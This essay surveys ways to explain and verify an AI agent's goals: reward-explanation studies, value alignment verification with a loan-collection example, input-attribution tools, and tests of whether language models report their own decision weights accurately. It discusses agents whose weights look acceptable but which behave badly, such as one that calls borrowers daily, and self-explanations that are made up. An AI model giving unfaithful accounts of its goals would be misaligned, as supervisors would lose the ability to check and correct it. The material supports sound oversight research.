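Influence scores don't directly reveal an agent's goals. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), a proposal for robots that learn people's goals, distinguishes two ways to convey a robot's goals. A designer can show people the features and weights in the robot's reward function, or show them what the robot does and let them work out its goals. For example, the lender's officer could read that one complaint counts as much as 400 recovered, or watch how the agent handles a few accounts.

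*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a range of explanations for reward functions with different numbers of features. Direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features. But people understood less and worked harder as features were added, and their workload was higher when the information was complete or nearly complete. The next best approach was abstraction, which describes the reward function in simpler, broader terms. For example, a lender might replace separate weights for complaints about calls, letters and visits with a single weight for all complaints. When there were many features, people had a lower workload with abstractions and rated them more favourably.

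Abstraction could still hide what the supervisor needs to see. An officer who knows only the overall weight the agent gives to complaints can't tell that it almost ignores complaints about visits. In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) stresses that designers need to choose abstractions that suit the task and the user.

More recently, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) found that telling people which feature a robot had wrong worked better than showing them its behaviour. The robot's learned reward function didn't properly specify one of the features that mattered. Some participants got an explanation naming that feature, some watched the robot act, and some got no guidance. All of them then demonstrated the task so that the robot could correct its reward function. Those who got the explanation overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, while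 those who had watched the robot often misidentified it.

Workload was about the same in all three groups. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because one named feature is much less to take in than a full list of weights. The robot also learned better from the demonstrations that followed explanations, but only when it used a method that assumed people had been attending to the named feature. The explanations are useful to a supervisor because the robot's software picked out the doubtful goal, so people didn't have to find it by comparing every weight with their own.

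Sanneman also measured how well people's goals matched an agent's and found two components. Feature alignment is how similar a person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar the behaviour they would choose is. One does not guarantee the other, though an officer may assume it does.

### Different weights that lead to the same choice

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) starts from an older mathematical result that infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour. An agent whose reward weights differ from the supervisor's may therefore act exactly as the supervisor wants.

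Suppose the agent for overdue loans has only two goals, recovering money and avoiding complaints, and four ways of handling an account. The table shows the predicted results of each way and its total value under four pairs of weights. The first weight in each pair is per thousand recovered and the second is per complaint.

| Course of action | Thousands recovered | Complaints | Officer (1, −1) | Agent 1 (10, −10) | Agent 2 (1, −5) | Agent 3 (1, −0.4) |
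|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write off the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer a repayment plan | 4 | 0 | **4** | **40** | **4** | 4 |
| Call every day | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 | −5 | **4.2** |
| Go to court | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −24 | 3.6 |

An officer who compared each agent's weights with their own, one by one, would probably approve Agent 3, the only agent that behaves badly. Its weights are the closest to the officer's, but it calls the borrower every day. Agent 1's weights are ten times the officer's, and Agent 2's penalty for complaints is five times the officer's, yet both offer the repayment plan, as the officer would.

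A better test checks whether the weights lead to the right choice. Let w₁ be the weight on money and w₂ the weight on complaints. The repayment plan comes out best if it beats each alternative:

- writing off the debt: 4w₁ > 0
- calling every day: −w₁ − 2w₂ > 0
- going to court: −2w₁ − 6w₂ > 0

The weight on money has to be positive, and the penalty for a complaint has to be more than half the weight on a thousand recovered. Any weights that meet those two conditions also meet the one for court, so the officer doesn't need to check it. Agents 1 and 2 pass, but Agent 3 fails because its penalty is only 0.4.

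Brown and colleagues generalise this to agents that act over many steps. For every situation, the test compares each best action a with each worse action b:

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

The agent's weights are w′, and Φ contains the results that would follow if the agent then behaved as the tester wants. Software removes the redundant comparisons. The difference has to be strictly positive, because an agent whose weights are all zero would rate all actions equally and might take any of them.

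The tester doesn't need to see the weights if the agent can say which of two courses of action it prefers. In an example where an agent had to cross an island without entering the water, two such questions were enough to verify any agent. This proof assumes that the agent always does what is best by its own weights, and that those weights apply to the same features as the tester's. Watching an agent act can't prove exact agreement, since it might act differently next time in the same situation.

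When people can't state their weights, evaluators have to build the test from people's preferences. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulation. With simulated preferences, the best tests separated good agents from bad ones perfectly, and one of them had only six questions. With real people's preferences, a pilot test was right 72% of the time.

Passing a test for one environment doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. Suppose that for a new borrower, daily calls would recover 8,000 with two complaints, while a repayment plan would still recover 4,000 with none. Under the officer's weights, the calls score 6 and the plan scores 4, but under Agent 2's weights, the calls score −2 and the plan scores 4. The officer and Agent 2 agreed about the first borrower, but the difference in their weights leads them to disagree about this one.

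Brown and colleagues proved that two specially designed environments are enough to verify an agent across every environment with the same situations and the same reward function. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the agent would do in it. A lender could do this in a toy simulation but could hardly do it with real borrowers.

### Scoring what a language-model agent reads

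Agents built on language models rarely have a short list of goal weights that anyone can inspect. Their inputs are also less structured than a form with three fields, because at each step the model may receive instructions, documents, search results and its own earlier notes.

Software can still score those inputs with LIME's method. The software removes different combinations of passages, measures how likely the model is to give its original answer each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. ContextCite, a tool from 2024, applies this method to the material that a language model reads.

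Suppose the lender's agent offers a repayment plan after reading the lender's policy and an email from the borrower:

| Passages left in | Chance of the same decision |
|---|---|
| Policy and email | 90% |
| Policy only | 80% |
| Email only | 30% |
| Neither | 20% |

The formula 20 + 60 × policy + 10 × email fits these results exactly, where each passage counts as 1 if present and 0 if removed. The policy scores 60 points and the email scores 10.

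An agent's own notes make an input's influence harder to measure. If the agent summarised the email at step two and makes the offer at step six, removing the email at step six may change nothing, because the agent still has the summary. The email then scores close to zero even though the offer depended on it. A tester could remove the email at the start and rerun all six steps, but this takes more computation, and the agent may act so differently that the two offers are hard to compare.

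Long outputs have to be compared by similarity, because a model seldom writes exactly the same text twice. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes TokenSHAP, which removes single words or parts of words from a prompt and compares the new response with the original. Vitale and colleagues found such scores hard to interpret because they are spread over many small pieces of text. Their own method, FeatureSHAP, groups the pieces into units a programmer would recognise, such as the task description or a requirement about capital letters, and estimates a Shapley value for each unit.

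In one test, the researchers added irrelevant text to prompts and confirmed that the model's output stayed the same. FeatureSHAP gave the added text negligible scores. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the method scores text by how much it changes the output, and the researchers had chosen text that didn't change it.

Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 professionals who regularly use language models for programming. Respondents found the scores meaningful and felt the scores helped them make decisions about the model's output, but these opinions don't show that the scores improved their decisions.

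One of the paper's examples shows why a programmer might struggle to judge code by the scores. If a requirement scores close to zero, the model may have ignored it, and the code could be wrong, or the model may have met it without needing to be told. The programmer has to check the code to find out which. The score is still useful if it leads them to check a requirement they would otherwise have forgotten.

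A language model can also turn the scores into a readable paragraph. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations from SHAP scores, then acted as judges in place of human readers. The explanations never improved their accuracy across five tasks and 2,730 judgements.

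In the first task, the judges chose which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time with the scores and the forecasting model's accuracy statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the text. But 29 of the 60 errors fell into the same range, so always choosing that range would have been right 48% of the time. Because the judges did worse than that both with and without the text, the task is weak evidence about whether better readers would benefit from the text.

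More worryingly, when the forecasting model received inputs unlike its training data, judges who read the text became worse at flagging its predictions as unreliable. The text tended to make the strange inputs seem reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues also found that the text made judges more confident, and a control with placebo text indicated that the presence of text, rather than its content, caused this. Human readers may react differently, and both judges are older models. Still, a fluent explanation of a strange input could easily reassure an officer who would have been suspicious of the raw numbers.

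### Asking the model for its own weights

A supervisor can also ask a language model directly how much weight it gives each consideration. But MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* notes that a model's account of its thinking isn't guaranteed to reflect how it reached its decision. To test such accounts, researchers need to know how much weight the model actually gave each consideration.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by giving models weights that the researchers had set. They made up 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight from −100 to +100 for each attribute, then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The training data did not include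 the weights.

The researchers estimated the weights that the models had actually learned by fitting a regression to 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices, and they couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

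| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers chose and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model used and reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row confirms that the models' reports weren't just guesses about what most people would prefer. But with a correlation of 0.54, the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Additional training on correct reports for half of the characters raised this share to about 55% when the models were tested on the other half.

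Before this training, the models reported their weights about as accurately as people did for films. Even after it, they were less accurate than people were for homes. The comparison is rough because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled attributes from 100 different kinds of choice.

Training in accurate reporting also improved the models' descriptions of preferences that the researchers hadn't given them. This matters for supervision because nobody chose the preferences of most models in use. Plunkett and colleagues claim only that the models' reports carry information about how they decide, not that the models look inward in any deeper sense. The experiments tested models from 2024 on simple choices between two options, and none of the models had a reason to mislead.

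Later work has extended the approach from preferences to a model's internal computations. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, a 2026 conference paper, has a model explain patterns in its own internal activity. Without further training, the model sometimes produced explanations that sounded sensible but were entirely made up. Training a small add-on on patterns with known meanings made the explanations more reliable. This result concerns what a pattern represents, not how much a goal counts in a decision.

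The loan officer could combine the agent's report with the kind of test Brown and colleagues propose. If the agent reports that a complaint is as bad as losing 1,000, the officer can give it test accounts where daily calls would recover 5,000 with two complaints and a repayment plan would recover 4,000 with none. An agent that keeps choosing the calls isn't using the weights it reported. If it chooses the plan, the report may be right, but the choice would also fit any other report that treats a complaint as worse than losing 500. The officer would need accounts with other trade-offs to narrow the range.
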